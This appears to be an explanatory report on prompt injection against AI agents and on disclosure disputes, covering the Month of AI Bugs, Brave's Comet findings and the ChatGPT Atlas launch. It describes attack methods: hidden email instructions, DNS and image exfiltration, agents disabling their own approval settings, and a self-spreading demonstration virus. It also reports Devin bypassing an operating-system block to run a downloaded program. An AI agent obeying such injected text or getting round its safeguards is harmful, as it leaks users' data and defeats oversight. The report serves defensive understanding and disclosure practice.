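# How security researchers respond when companies release AI agents with known prompt injection flaws

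## AI agents, prompt injection and how security flaws are reported

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read files or web pages, run commands or send messages for a user. Companies now sell agents for web browsers, mailboxes, office documents and programmers' terminals. These agents routinely read text that strangers wrote, and no known method reliably stops them from following instructions hidden in it. In a prompt injection attack, text makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. The attack is indirect when the text is in content the agent reads during its work, such as an email or a web page.

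Vendors release AI agents knowing that they are vulnerable to prompt injection, and OpenAI has conceded that the problem may never be fully solved. Researchers report new ways to exploit it through channels that the software industry built for other kinds of flaws. Since August 2025, this has led to repeated public disputes about what vendors have to fix, what they have to tell users, and sometimes whether they should have released the product at all.

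### One injection from start to finish

Suppose a company gives its staff an email assistant that can search a mailbox, open messages and send mail. An attacker sends one employee, Dana, an email that looks like a supplier's newsletter. Near the bottom, the attacker has added instructions for any AI assistant that handles the email to find the latest message about bank details and forward it to an outside address. The instructions are in white type on a white background, so Dana never sees them.

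In the morning Dana asks for a summary of her new mail. The program around the model starts a document with the developer's standing instructions and Dana's request. When the model calls the tool for opening messages, the program adds the full text of each message to the same document. Software turns the whole document into a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments that language models work with. That sequence contains both Dana's words and the attacker's, and the model repeatedly computes a likely next token from it.

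Usually the continuation is a summary. If the hidden paragraph works, the continuation is a tool call, a short structured line that names the mail-sending tool, the message to forward and the address. The program can't distinguish this call from one that Dana's own request prompted, so it runs the call with Dana's credentials and sends the bank details outside the company. This last step, sending private data to an attacker, is called exfiltration. The model then writes the summary, and Dana reads it.

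The attacker did not guess a password or find a mistake in the code. The same newsletter might not work every time, because a model's output varies.

The term "prompt injection" dates from September 2022. Simon Willison, an open-source developer who has written about the problem ever since, recalls in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that he named it after SQL injection, an older attack on databases, because both come from mixing trusted and untrusted text. He complains that many people now confuse it with jailbreaking, where a user gets a chatbot to say something its maker forbids. Developers who make that mistake tend to dismiss the issue, because they see an embarrassing chatbot as the model maker's problem and not theirs.

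In 2023 Abdelnabi, Greshake and colleagues published *Not what you've signed up for*, an early paper on indirect prompt injection against real applications that pull in outside content. Demonstrations against commercial products soon followed, and Willison lists fourteen between April 2023 and February 2025, including attacks on ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack, Microsoft Copilot and OpenAI's Operator. He says vendors fixed almost all of these flaws promptly, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. The models remained about as likely to follow an attacker's text as before.

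### Why databases have a remedy and prompts do not

SQL is a language that programs use to query databases. A carelessly written website might look up a customer by inserting the visitor's text into the middle of a query. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can then end the query early and add their own command, which the database runs.

Parameterised queries prevent this. The program first sends the database a query with an empty slot, and the database works out the query's structure. The program then sends the visitor's text, which fills the slot as a value. The structure is already fixed, so the text cannot become a command, whatever it contains. Developers who use parameterised queries throughout therefore do not need to guess what attackers will type.

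A language model has no comparable stage at which the structure is fixed. This is David C's central argument in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025. He argues that a model does not distinguish instructions from data and only predicts the next token. The usual defences (detecting suspicious text, training models to prioritise real instructions, marking outside content as data) try to add that distinction to a technology that lacks it. He thinks prompt injection may never have a remedy like the one for SQL injection.

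David C prefers to think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into using them. Developers can normally fix such a program, but he doubts that anyone can fix the model. He advises organisations to treat prompt injection as a risk that will remain whatever precautions they take, and to ask whether a language model suits the job if they cannot accept that risk.

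Model makers have tried to supply the missing boundary with role tags. The provider's software places these markers around each stretch of the sequence to label it as the developer's instructions, the user's request, the model's own reasoning, its answer, or a tool's output. Model makers also train the model to obey user text and to treat tool text as information. Dana's newsletter would arrive inside tool tags. If models relied on the tags, the hidden paragraph would have no authority, however its author worded it.

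Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models rely on the tags. They wrapped identical copies of neutral web text in five different role tags and recorded the model's internal activations. They then trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to estimate from those activations which tag surrounds a token. Because the copies differed only in their tags, the probe could learn only how the tags affected the activations.

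The researchers then ran the probe on conversations whose tags they had removed or swapped. In a chat about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, the probe gave the model's reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning with the original tags, 83% with every tag removed, and 85% with the whole conversation wrapped in user tags. Text that sounded like reasoning registered on the probe as reasoning, even when it was tagged as user text.

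A user-like command inside a tool's output is the main concern for agents. Ye and colleagues re-tagged user messages from 200 real conversations as tool output and ran them through four models. Probes still scored the messages at 76% to 88% as user text. The tag had some effect (in one model the score fell from 99.7% to 87.6%), but far too little to serve as a security boundary.

The researchers also tested whether the probe's scores predict whether an attack succeeds. They had an agent with access to a file of secrets summarise web pages that each contained the same hidden request to upload the file. They varied only the wording around the request, using 212 versions across 1,000 attempts. The attacks succeeded 2% of the time when the probe scored the request as least like user text, and 70% of the time when it scored the request as most like user text.

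Forged reasoning worked even better. In a similar test, ordinary injections succeeded 0–2% of the time against every model except gpt-oss-20b, where they succeeded 26% of the time. When the page also contained fake reasoning written in the model's own style, the rates rose to 56–70%. In the chat version of the experiment, paraphrasing the forged reasoning to keep its argument but remove the model's stylistic habits reduced the success rate from 61% to 10%. A paraphrase can change more than style, so the comparison does not perfectly isolate style's effect, but the drop is hard to explain if models treat text according to its label.

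Ye and colleagues conclude that today's models resist injection mostly by recognising attacks that appeared in their training, and that they cannot reliably identify where text came from. This conclusion is probably less certain for the largest models than for small ones, because the probes covered four open models of 20 to 120 billion parameters.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge this limit in their write-up of *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026). They add that the leading closed models now mostly withstand forged reasoning, apparently because the models have learned to rely less on their own reasoning. They also leave open whether better training could produce a reliable boundary, so they are a little more hopeful than David C.

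The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit whose lists of common flaws help developers set priorities, gives much the same diagnosis in its June 2026 report on agents, which Help Net Security summarises in *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026). OWASP calls the root cause architectural because the model receives system instructions, user requests and retrieved text as one stream of tokens. It links prompt injection to six of the ten categories in its list of risks for agents. The previous year's edition mostly described plausible threats, but the new one cites published vulnerabilities, vendors' notices and breach reports for nearly every category.

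There is less evidence of actual harm than that might suggest. In August, OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its separate Top 10 for language-model applications, in which practitioners ranked prompt injection first for the third year running. Yet a ranking by recorded incidents alone would have left it off the list, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). OWASP's explanation is that teams work hard to prevent injection, so few clear cases reach a public database. That may well be right, but the count could also be low because attackers have so far found easier ways in.

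Models have become harder to fool. In *163 posts tagged "prompt-injection"*, on his blog, Willison describes a public challenge that Fernando Irarrázaval set in 2026. Anyone could email his assistant, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with explicit rules against acting on instructions in mail, and try to extract a secret. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and none succeeded. But Ye and colleagues cite a May 2026 paper in which automated attacks succeeded 11% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 25% against GPT-5.4. The results aren't directly comparable, because a single assistant with one narrow job is easier to defend.

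Willison took the challenge as a sign of real progress but still would not trust an agent with irreversible actions. Some arithmetic supports his caution, because even if 6,000 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could be as high as about 1 in 2,000 (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). At that rate, an attacker who sent one message to each of 100,000 mailboxes would get into about 50. Attempts by people who learn from their failures are also not independent, so even this bound holds only for attackers no better than the participants. Developers don't need to estimate such a rate for parameterised queries, which prevent SQL injection by keeping data separate from commands.

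### The lethal trifecta

Nobody can promise that a model will ignore hostile text, so much of the practical advice is about what an agent can do once it has followed some. Willison's best-known contribution to this advice is the "lethal trifecta", his name for the combination of private data, untrusted content and outside communication in one agent. Dana's assistant has all three because it can read her mailbox, receives mail from strangers and can send messages.

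An attacker can steal data this way only if the assistant reads untrusted text, has access to private data and can send information out. Without the sending tool, the hidden paragraph could still distort Dana's summary, but the assistant couldn't send the bank details to anyone. An assistant that read only mail from colleagues would probably never read the paragraph, and one that worked in an empty mailbox would have nothing to forward. In each case the model is as easy to mislead as before, but ordinary software protects the data, and that software behaves the same way every time.

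Cutting off an agent's outside communication is hard because it covers much more than email. An agent that can load an image from the web, call an online service or show the user a link to click can pass information to whoever runs the server at the other end. Anthropic restricted the tool that lets its Claude chatbot fetch web pages to addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, so that an attacker could not have Claude write stolen data into an address of the attacker's choosing. In July 2026 Willison reported that Ayush Paul had found a gap. The tool also followed links on pages it had already fetched, and the choice of links could spell out information. Paul used this to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic closed the gap but did not pay Paul, saying that its own staff had already found it.

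A user can also create the combination without noticing, because many agents accept add-on tools from different makers. A mail reader from one company and a web tool from another may each be harmless alone. Willison points out that no single vendor can prevent users from combining them.

Meta has turned the trifecta into a rule of thumb, the "Agents Rule of Two", for agents that work without human approval. Ariel Fogel, a researcher at the security firm Pillar Security and a contributor to OWASP, considers both ideas useful for limiting damage but warns against treating them as complete defences. In a talk reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026), he said that research had already shown attacks that work with only two of the properties present. An attacker who wants to delete files or corrupt a program, for example, does not need to send data anywhere.

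A stricter approach limits what the agent may do after it has read something untrusted. Willison describes a 2025 paper by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues that sets out six such designs. In one, the agent lists its tool calls before it opens any outside content and cannot add to the list later. If Dana asked for a summary, her assistant would list only opening messages and writing text, so the hidden paragraph could spoil the summary but could not make the assistant send mail. But Dana could no longer tell the assistant to read her mail and deal with whatever comes up, which is the kind of task vendors advertise agents for.

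### How ordinary flaws get reported

The customs for reporting security flaws developed around conventional software. A researcher who finds a vulnerability, a weakness that an attacker could exploit, reports it privately to the vendor. If the vendor is hard to reach or several vendors share the flaw, the researcher can instead report it to a go-between such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University. The researcher then keeps the flaw private for a period called an embargo. The vendor reproduces the problem, writes a patch and releases it.

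The vendor then publishes a security advisory that describes the flaw, the affected versions and the fix. The flaw usually also gets a CVE, a public identifier for a single vulnerability, which users and scanning programs can use to check whether a system is affected. After that, the researcher can publish the details and take credit. This process is called coordinated disclosure, though many people still call it responsible disclosure.

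Many vendors also run a bug bounty, a programme that pays for reports of flaws within a stated scope. The scope normally follows the vendor's threat model, which states which attackers and actions the product should withstand. If a report is outside the scope, the vendor may neither pay for it nor fix the flaw. Some vendors add a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who test the product in good faith.

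Researchers have argued over this arrangement for some thirty years. In the 1990s many of them practised full disclosure, which means publishing a flaw without waiting for the vendor to fix it, often on mailing lists such as Bugtraq. They had seen vendors fail to act on private reports for months. They argued that attackers might already know of a flaw, and that users could at least stop using a product they knew to be unsafe. Vendors answered that every such post helped people exploit flaws they could never have found themselves. Scott Culp of Microsoft made this argument in a 2001 essay against what he called "information anarchy", after a year of damaging worms. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier replied that vendors had little reason to hurry without the threat of publication.

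Most of the field has since settled on reporting flaws privately and giving the company a deadline to fix them. The CERT Coordination Center generally allows 45 days, and Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in both Google's and other companies' products, allows 90. Companies that miss the deadline risk full disclosure of the flaw.

Both camps assumed that a patch would come. They disagreed about whether secrecy or publicity would bring it sooner and leave fewer people exposed in the meantime. That assumption still holds for much of what goes wrong with agents. OWASP counted 22 security advisories for Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code and 57 for the workflow platform n8n. One CVE in OpenAI's Codex CLI concerned its sandbox, which enforces limits on what the agent can reach. The agent's own output could change those limits, a flaw that developers can fix in ordinary code.

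Prompt injection fits the scheme badly. If a researcher reports the attack on Dana's assistant, the vendor might respond by blocking mail to unfamiliar addresses. That closes the reported route, and the vendor may reasonably mark the report as fixed. But the model will still follow hidden instructions, and another researcher may soon find another route, such as the assistant loading images from any server. Whether the vendor has fixed one flaw or failed to fix the underlying one depends largely on how a flaw is defined, and so does the date the embargo should end. An honest advisory about the underlying weakness would have to list every version as affected, and the only remedy it could offer users would be to give the agent less access. The report is also hard to reproduce when the same attack works only some of the time.

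Reporting these flaws can also be difficult. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared twelve systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and consulted 49 experts. Many AI researchers did not know which channels existed or which covered a given flaw. Google, for example, defines four categories of prompt attack but accepts only three in its vulnerability programme. Eight of the twelve systems coordinate with other organisations and nine allow public disclosure, but recipients do not pass reports on by default. A researcher whose attack works against several companies' models therefore has to find and fill in a separate form for each company.

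The threat of publication after 90 days gives a vendor a reason to ship a patch if it can, but helps little when the vendor can only limit the attack. The researcher must then either publish a method that still works or stay silent about a danger that users face every day.

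## Daily public reports on coding agents in the Month of AI Bugs

Johann Rehberger, an independent security researcher, faced this choice with several companies at once in the summer of 2025. He had spent months testing AI agents, mainly coding agents, which read a programmer's files, write code and run commands. In August he published about one report a day on his blog, Embrace The Red, in a series he called the Month of AI Bugs. The blog's *Wrap Up* lists 29 posts. Twenty-eight described flaws in agents, and the last combined several of those flaws into a demonstration virus.

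### Aims and disclosure rules

In Embrace The Red's *The Month of AI Bugs 2025* (2025), Rehberger wrote that he wanted developers, testers and users to recognise common mistakes before they deployed an agent. He also wanted to counter marketing for systems that nobody yet knows how to build securely, and he urged customers to ask vendors, "can this even be secure?" On a separate website for the series, Embrace The Red's *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025), he added that he would draw attention to unresponsive vendors "to encourage accountability and timely action".

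He reported each coding agent's flaws to its vendor before publishing. If the vendor fixed a flaw, he described it afterwards and usually thanked the security team. If the vendor stopped answering, he kept asking, and published once he thought the customary waiting period was over. His posts on these vendors mostly cite 90 or 120 days, but he announced no single deadline for all vendors, and he published on the code editor Windsurf after about twelve weeks.

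His dealings with All Hands AI, the company behind the coding agent OpenHands, show how he treated an unresponsive vendor. According to Embrace The Red's *OpenHands and the Lethal Trifecta*, he reported on 13 March 2025 that a web page could make the agent leak a user's access token for GitHub, the site where many programmers store their code. He asked again a week later and got no reply. On 30 March he opened a public ticket, which didn't describe the flaw but complained that nobody was reviewing security reports, and someone promised to look. He dropped the flaw from a conference keynote because there was no fix. In June, after 90 days had passed, he sent All Hands AI a question and got no answer. In July he told the company that he would publish in August. He published on 9 August and received a reply the same day.

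### How the vendors answered

The table groups the 28 reports by product. "Unanswered" means the vendor was not replying to questions about a fix, even if it had acknowledged the report. "Open" means the vendor had rejected the report or had long known of the flaw without fixing it. A dash marks an uncertain detail.

| Product (number of posts) | Type of harm | Reported | Vendor's answer | State at publication |
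|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (1) | Leak of chat history and memories | October 2024 | No update despite repeated questions | Unanswered |
| ChatGPT Codex (1) | Remote control of the agent's machine | 10 June 2025 | Closed the same day as "Not Applicable" | Open |
| Anthropic's Filesystem server (1) | Access to files outside the permitted folder | 1 June 2025 | Already tracking the flaw | Fixed, CVE |
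| Cursor (1) | Leak of keys and stored memories | 30 June 2025 | Resolved on 7 July, released on 29 July | Fixed, CVE |
| Amp (3) | Unapproved commands; hidden instructions; data leak | Early July 2025 (commands) | Fixed the command flaw within days | Fixed |
| Devin (3) | Remote control; leak of secrets; files exposed online | 6 April 2025 | Acknowledged, then silence | Unanswered |
| OpenHands (2) | Leak of access token; remote control | 13 March 2025 | Acknowledged, then silence | Unanswered |
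| Claude Code (1) | Leak of keys | 26 May 2025 | Rated high severity, fixed on 6 June | Fixed, CVE |
| GitHub Copilot (1) | Unapproved commands | – | Patched on 12 August | Fixed, CVE |
| Google Jules (3) | Data leak; remote control; hidden instructions | May 2025; February 2024 (hidden instructions) | – | One open, two – |
| Amazon Q Developer (3) | Leak of secrets; unapproved commands; hidden instructions | 5 July 2025 (commands) | Added approval prompts on 17 and 29 July | Fixed, no CVE |
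| Windsurf (3) | Leak of secrets; lasting leak through memory; hidden instructions | 30 May 2025 | Acknowledged, then silence | Unanswered |
| AWS Kiro (1) | Unapproved commands | 15 July 2025 | Fixed by 5 August | Fixed, no CVE |
| Deep research agents, Manus, Cline, Windsurf's add-on tools (4) | Data leaks; an editor exposed online; missing controls | – | – | – |

Vendors had fixed the flaws in 11 of the 28 reports. Nine reports were unanswered and two were open. The status of the other six, two on Jules and the four in the last row, is uncertain. Some vendors account for several reports, but counting by product gives a similar split. Of the thirteen products with at least one known outcome, seven had fixes, four had unanswered reports and two had open flaws.

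One of the two open cases involves OpenAI's Codex. OpenAI had given Codex internet access in June, but left it off by default and warned users about turning it on. The feature came with a ready-made list of 71 permitted domains for downloading software, and Rehberger found that anyone could rent a server under one of them. He says in Embrace The Red's *Turning ChatGPT Codex Into A ZombAI Agent* that OpenAI closed his report on the day he sent it, although the company had asked for feedback on the list in its documentation.

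Google's Gemini models follow instructions written in invisible Unicode characters, so a programmer could approve a bug report without seeing the commands in it. Rehberger complains in Embrace The Red's *Google Jules is Vulnerable To Invisible Prompt Injection* that Google had known of the flaw for over a year and that every product built on Gemini inherited it.

### Claude Code: a fix in eleven days

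Claude Code runs in a programmer's terminal and normally asks before it executes a command. Rehberger noticed that a few harmless-looking commands ran without an approval prompt. He found the list of exempt commands in the program's code and asked Claude which of them an attacker could abuse. He writes in Embrace The Red's *Claude Code* that Claude picked out four network tools for looking up internet addresses.

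An attacker can steal data through a DNS lookup. To find a site's address, a computer sends the site's name to a name server, and the domain's owner can run that server and record every name requested. If an injected instruction gets an agent to look up a name containing a secret key, the owner receives the key. Rehberger planted such an instruction in a source file. Claude refused his first, direct versions but complied once he disguised his aim, and the user saw no approval prompt.

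He reported this to Anthropic on 26 May 2025 and proposed removing the four tools from the list. Anthropic rated the flaw's severity 7.1 out of 10 and told him on 6 June that it had fixed the problem. Claude Code updates itself, so most users probably had the fix long before he published on 11 August. The model could still follow a hidden instruction, but the program would now ask the user before running these commands.

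GitHub reserved the identifier CVE-2025-55284 for the flaw on 12 August and published the record on 16 August, according to MITRE's *Claude Code's Permissive Default Allowlist Enables Unauthorized File Read and Network Exfiltration* (2025). For the ten weeks between the fix and the published record, a company that relied on CVEs had no way to learn that an old copy of Claude Code was unsafe.

### Devin: four months without an answer

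Cognition sells Devin as an AI software engineer. Devin works on a cloud machine with a browser, a command line and unrestricted internet access. Customers can send it tasks through the workplace chat service Slack and leave it to work unsupervised. Rehberger paid $500 for a month's access. Embrace The Red's *I Spent $500 To Test Devin AI For Prompt Injection* describes how he asked Devin to look into a bug report that linked to a supposed support tool. Devin followed the link to a page he controlled, downloaded a program and tried to run it. When the operating system blocked the program, Devin changed the file's permissions and tried again. This gave Rehberger remote control of the machine and access to any secrets stored on it.

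Two more posts reported that Devin could send out secrets through its command line, its browser or an image in the chat window, and that it had a tool that could make the machine's files available to anyone on the internet. Slack did not automatically load previews of links that Devin posted, so Cognition had apparently closed that familiar route for leaking data.

Rehberger reported all of this on 6 April. Cognition acknowledged the report within days but never answered his questions about a fix or a joint publication date. He published on 6 August, 122 days after his report. He had recommended blocking outside connections by default and asking for the user's approval outside the chat. These changes would have reduced Devin's independence, which is much of what Cognition sells. But he had also asked Cognition to tell customers not to connect Devin to a private network and to warn them that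 an attacker could steal any secret on its machine, neither of which required solving prompt injection.

Willison, reviewing the first half of the series, thought that fixing most of the remaining flaws would make the products much less useful. That explains much about Devin, but not why All Hands AI left OpenHands leaking data through images. Its developers could have stopped the agent from loading images from unknown servers with little effect on users. Sourcegraph fixed this kind of flaw in Amp, as Rehberger reports in Embrace The Red's *Data Exfiltration via Image Rendering Fixed in Amp Code*. For flaws like this, the vendor's attention to security reports probably mattered more than technical difficulty.

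### Why he published a series

Rehberger first thought of a month of AI bugs in 2023, when OpenAI added plugins to ChatGPT and outside developers quickly produced many vulnerable ones. Security researchers had used the format before. In July 2006 H. D. Moore, the creator of the Metasploit testing toolkit, published a web browser flaw every day in his Month of Browser Bugs. Others ran similar months on operating-system kernels, Apple software and the programming language PHP. The organisers of the Month of Apple Bugs, in January 2007, generally published without telling Apple first. Rehberger also published daily, but he notified vendors privately first.

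Together, Rehberger's reports showed different companies making the same mistake within a few weeks of each other. Amp, GitHub Copilot and AWS Kiro could all edit the settings that determined which actions needed user approval. A hidden instruction could therefore make the agent switch off its approval prompts and then run any command. In Embrace The Red's *AWS Kiro*, Rehberger says he reported the flaw on the day Amazon released the product.

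Rehberger called the common pattern the "AI Kill Chain", in which an injection reaches the model, the model misuses its privileges as a confused deputy, and a tool runs without anyone's approval. In a later paper on the series, he blamed design failures across the industry, such as relying on the model's own output as a security control. He has since developed this criticism in an essay on the "normalization of deviance".

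For the final post, Rehberger drew on the earlier ones to build AgentHopper, a demonstration virus that spread when a programmer asked an agent to analyse infected code. It carried separate instructions for GitHub Copilot, Amp, Amazon Q and Kiro, and copied itself into the programmer's other projects. The vendors had already fixed the flaws it used in all four products, and Rehberger made it wait for approval before spreading.

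### Reception and later changes

Willison (2025), in *The Summer of Johann*, called the series "fantastic and horrifying". He had written in 2022 that perhaps some systems should not be built until prompt injection had a robust solution, and he now observed that companies had built them anyway. *Claude Code* (2025), a weary post on jmason.ie, compared the Claude Code attack to the tones people once used to trick telephone networks into giving them free calls, and expressed the wish that AI developers would stop reinventing old vulnerabilities.

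Most of the known fixes came before the posts, so private reporting deserves the credit for them. Publication seems to have prompted some vendors to act, though. On 14 August, days after the OpenHands posts, Brennan (2025) published *Mitigating Prompt Injection Attacks in Software Agents* on the company's blog, conceding that a model's refusals are "a soft block, not a hard one". He promised users control over which domains the agent could visit, optional approval prompts in the web version and a detector for injections. Brennan mentioned proof-of-concept attacks without naming Rehberger, but the timing suggests a connection.

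AWS responded more directly. In Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer*, Rehberger had objected that AWS issued no CVE for a flaw with the same impact as the one Microsoft had listed for GitHub Copilot. On 7 October, nearly three months after the first fix, AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) named his series, listed the affected versions and thanked him and two other reporters, but AWS still assigned no CVE. Kiro's new approval prompts appeared only in its "Supervised" mode, not in the more independent "Autopilot" mode.

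*Agentic ProbLLMs* (Rehberger, 2025), the slides for a conference talk, reports that OpenAI had closed the ChatGPT leak by December. Google had still not dealt with invisible instructions in Gemini, and the flaw now also affected its new code editor, Antigravity. Cursor's first repair, shipped in version 1.3, may have been incomplete. In October, the diagram feature behind the leak received a second CVE covering versions up to 1.6 (GCVE, *Cursor*, 2025).

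### Whether the posts armed attackers

Critics of full disclosure have long objected that it gives attackers methods they would not have found themselves. That objection is weak for the 11 reports on fixed flaws but serious for the 11 that were unanswered or open. Attackers could learn from those posts immediately, while many Devin customers would never see a researcher's blog, though Cognition could have warned them all by email.

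Rehberger defends the reports by arguing that silence left users exposed without their knowledge, and that they could act on his advice without waiting for the vendor. A Devin customer, for example, could remove secrets from Devin's machine the same day. Other researchers were finding the same flaws. Rehberger credits two people who separately reported the GitHub Copilot flaw, and Elad Beber had told Anthropic about the Filesystem flaw before Rehberger did. Attackers could presumably find them too, and they did not always need a new method. Embrace The Red's *ZombAI Exploit with OpenHands* describes an attack on OpenHands that reused the text of Rehberger's earlier attack on an Anthropic agent.

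There is little evidence that the posts caused harm, but the available checks came too early to be conclusive. On 13 August, one day after the patch, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation of the GitHub Copilot flaw (MITRE, 2025). Brennan wrote the next day that his company had not yet seen a real attack on OpenHands.

Publishing the Devin and OpenHands flaws was probably right, since months of private reports had achieved so little and users could protect themselves in the meantime. The amount of detail Rehberger gave is harder to justify. In Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection*, he withheld the exact attack text until OpenAI had a fix, saying he wanted to raise awareness without releasing a full exploit. The next day he published the complete text of the Codex attack, although OpenAI had not fixed that flaw either.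 Codex users needed to know that the list of permitted domains was unsafe, but they could have changed that setting without seeing the text.

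## Browser agents released with an admitted flaw

Most of the agents Rehberger tested were tools for programmers, but in the same months companies began putting agents into web browsers for the general public. A browser agent reads the page the user has open and can click, type and visit other pages, often while the user is logged in to email, bank and shopping accounts. Unless the vendor restricts it, a browser agent has all three parts of the lethal trifecta, as do the browsers embedded in some coding tools.

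OpenAI released a browser agent, ChatGPT Atlas, in October 2025, and the company's security chief said the next day that prompt injection was unsolved. By then, researchers had been studying an earlier product, Perplexity's Comet, for two months.

### Brave's report on Comet

Comet is a browser with a built-in assistant, made by the AI search company Perplexity. In July 2025, Brave, which makes a rival browser, was building an agent for its own assistant, Leo. Two of its staff, Chaikin and Sahib, looked at how other companies had built theirs. They report in *Agentic Browser Security* that when a user asked Comet to summarise a page, Comet passed part of the page to its language model without separating it from the user's request.

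In the researchers' demonstration, a user opened a Reddit discussion and clicked the button to summarize it. One comment contained instructions behind a spoiler tag, which hides text until a reader clicks on it. Comet's assistant followed them. It looked up the user's email address, obtained a one-time login code from the user's open Gmail account and posted both in reply to the comment, which let the attacker take over the user's Perplexity account. The attacker needed only to post a comment on Reddit, not to control the site.

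Chaikin and Sahib reported the flaw to Perplexity on 25 July. Perplexity acknowledged the report and made a first fix within two days, but a retest on 28 July showed that the fix was incomplete. On 11 August Brave told Perplexity that it would publish in a week, and on 13 August a final test suggested that Perplexity had fixed the flaw. Brave published on 20 August, 26 days after its report. Further tests then showed that Perplexity still hadn't fully dealt with this kind of attack, so Chaikin and Sahib reported it again and added a note to their post.

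Brave waited much less than the customary 90 days before disclosing the flaw, but it mistakenly believed the flaw was fixed. This mistake is easy to make with prompt injection because a tester's attack can stop working either when the vendor closes the route or when the model only learns to refuse that wording.

Brave also had a commercial interest in the result. In the post that exposed Comet's flaw, Brave promised that its own agent would be safer and mentioned its nearly 100 million users. That interest probably influenced which product Brave examined and how soon it published. But it does little to discredit the finding, because Perplexity accepted the report and changed its product, and Brave published enough detail for others to check. Willison (2025), who doesn't sell a browser, wrote that Brave had "unsurprisingly found security holes you can drive a truck through".

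Chaikin and Sahib recommended that browsers treat everything on a page as untrusted, check each action the model proposes against the user's request, ask the user before sensitive steps such as sending email, and keep agentic browsing separate from ordinary browsing so that users don't enter it by accident. They also wrote that vendors must have robust defences before they deploy powerful browser agents. Read strictly, this was an argument against releasing such agents, because nobody had robust defences.

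Brave gave Perplexity notice of a second flaw on 2 October and published its report on 21 October, according to PPC Land. This time the instructions were hidden in an image, in text too faint for a person to notice, and Comet's assistant read them when the user took a screenshot. Brave also tested Fellou, another agentic browser, which followed a page's instructions when the user only asked it to open the page. OpenAI launched Atlas on the day Brave's report came out.

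### The launch of ChatGPT Atlas

Atlas was a Mac browser with an experimental "agent mode", in which ChatGPT clicked and typed in the user's browser. In his launch-day notes, Willison (2025) quoted OpenAI's statement on its help page that the agent could not run code in the browser, download files, install extensions or read saved passwords. OpenAI warned on the same page that these limits did not remove every risk and told users to monitor the agent. It said little about prompt injection in its launch announcement and mostly referred readers to a safety document for an agent it had released in July.

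Willison called the security and privacy risks "insurmountably high" and said he would not trust any browser agent until security researchers had attacked it thoroughly. *Cybersecurity experts warn OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas is vulnerable to attacks* (Nolan, 2025) reported that within two days users were posting successful injections. One showed that a button on a web page could make the agent overwrite the user's clipboard with a malicious link, which the user might later paste without looking. Another needed only a few words hidden in a Google Doc (Fortune, 2025).

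By 27 October the press was also reporting that Atlas could mistake a malformed web address for a user command, according to the OECD's *Prompt Injection Vulnerability in OpenAI's Atlas Browser Exposes Users to Security Risks* (2025). OpenAI could probably fix that with ordinary code that handles addresses more strictly. The Google Doc attack can't be fixed that way, because an agent that works on documents has to read them.

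In a comment that Futurism's *Agent Grift* reprints, Rehberger said that OpenAI's guardrails made attacks harder, but that a carefully written web page could still make Atlas show an attacker's text or use its tools.

Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, responded on X the day after the launch. He described OpenAI's testing and defences at length, then wrote that prompt injection "remains a frontier, unsolved security problem" and that attackers would spend significant time and resources exploiting it. His long-term goal was for users to trust the agent as they would a competent, security-aware colleague.

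Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, was glad that OpenAI had openly acknowledged the problem. He concluded from the statement that the company understood the risk and was investing seriously in protections, but he remained almost as sceptical of browser agents as before.

Other critics objected to the product itself. The University of Sydney (2025) published a commentary calling agent mode "dangerously vulnerable" because the access that made it useful also exposed the user. Srini Devadas of MIT similarly told Nolan that an assistant needs the user's data and privileges to be useful, and that an attacker who tricks the assistant has in effect tricked the user.

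George Chalhoub of University College London doubted that users were knowingly accepting this risk, because they could so easily import all their passwords and browsing history from Chrome. His fear that an agent might extract every password seems overstated for Atlas, given the limits on the help page, but the agent could still act in any account the user had let it access.

Stuckey's candour was useful to people who follow security news, but it probably did little for someone who downloaded Atlas on the first day and never saw his post. By Stuckey's own account, Atlas also fell short of Brave's standard that defences be robust before deployment. Brave nevertheless claimed some credit for the product. Sahib says in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* that OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations in Atlas. Atlas's confirmation requests and its option to browse without the user's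 accounts do resemble those recommendations.

### The safeguards and the user's part in them

OpenAI had trained the model behind Atlas by rewarding it for ignoring malicious instructions, and had added systems to detect and block attacks. Willison replied that blocking 99% of attacks is a failing grade in application security, because a motivated attacker will keep looking for one that gets through.

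He was more impressed by the rapid response system. Atlas depends on OpenAI's servers, so the company can look for new attacks across all its users and block any it finds for everyone. This should reduce how long each attack works, but it doesn't help the first people attacked.

In logged-out mode, the agent browses without the user's cookies, the small files websites use to recognise a logged-in user. A page that takes control of the agent then can't reach the user's mailbox, because the agent isn't logged in to it. Willison called this "very smart". It removes private data from the trifecta, and it works even if the model follows every injected instruction.

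Many tasks people want an agent to do require an account, however. For those, Stuckey recommended narrow requests, such as adding ingredients to a shopping cart, on very trusted sites. But trusted sites such as Gmail and Reddit can contain text from strangers, so users would have to judge what is on each page as well as who runs the site.

On sensitive sites such as banks, watch mode is supposed to pause the agent unless the user keeps its tab in view. Willison tried it on GitHub and an online banking site the day after launch, and both times Atlas carried on after he switched to another application. This was one quick test, and OpenAI may have changed the feature since.

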